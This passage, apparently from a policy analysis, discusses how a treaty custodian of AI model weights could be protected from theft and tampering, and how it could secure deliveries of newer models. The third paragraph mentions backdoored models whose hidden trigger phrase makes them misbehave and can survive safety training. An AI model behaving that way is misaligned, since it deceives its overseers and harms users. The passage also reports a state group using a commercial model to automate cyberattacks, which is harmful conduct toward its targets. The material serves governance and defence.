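If one of the five members secretly copies the weights, it breaks paragraph 2. If another state does so, the custodian has to rely on general international law, which is less clear. Kurosaki explains that France and the African Union treat any unauthorized access to a state's networks as a breach of sovereignty. Most Western states that accept sovereignty as a rule require some damage, loss of function or interference with government work before they find a breach, and Britain does not yet accept that such a rule exists. Copying weights harms neither the machines nor the model, so it may be lawful under the British view and that of most Western states. Austria holds that industrial cyber espionage can breach sovereignty, so it would be more likely to call the theft unlawful if it hosted the custodian.

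Legal protection is not enough in any of these cases, so the custodian depends mainly on encryption. Encryption protects a running model less well than a stored file. AI is also making attacks easier. Anthropic reported, in an account cited by RUSI, that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. In June 2026 the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced models would transform cyber attack and defence within months. A custodian would have to keep improving its security after signing the treaty, and it could use its own models to look for weaknesses.

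An intruder might also alter the weights instead of copying them. Each key holder should keep a digital fingerprint of the original file, which would no longer match the stored file if anyone changed a single number. The fingerprint would not reveal a fault present before the deposit, such as a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave when given a particular phrase. Norway should have experts test the model before accepting it, although Kurosaki notes that such behaviour can survive standard safety training.

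#### A refusal to deliver the next model

Immunities protect what a custodian already holds from interference, but they do not oblige anyone to give it more. For newer models, Norway could rely only on its contract with the developer, and an export ban might excuse the developer from performing it. Open models might then catch up with the stored one. Norway should therefore require the developer to deposit each new model before releasing it, and withhold part of the licence fee until the custodian has checked that the model works.

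A state could leave its old weights in the store and train a better model at home, which is a bigger problem for an agreement meant to stop any party from running a powerful model alone. Forethought's draft treaty addresses this by forbidding members to train models with more than 10^27 calculations unless the project approves and they accept oversight. That oversight would have to take place in the members' own data centres, so members would have to give inspectors a right to enter them, in addition to protecting the custodian's store.
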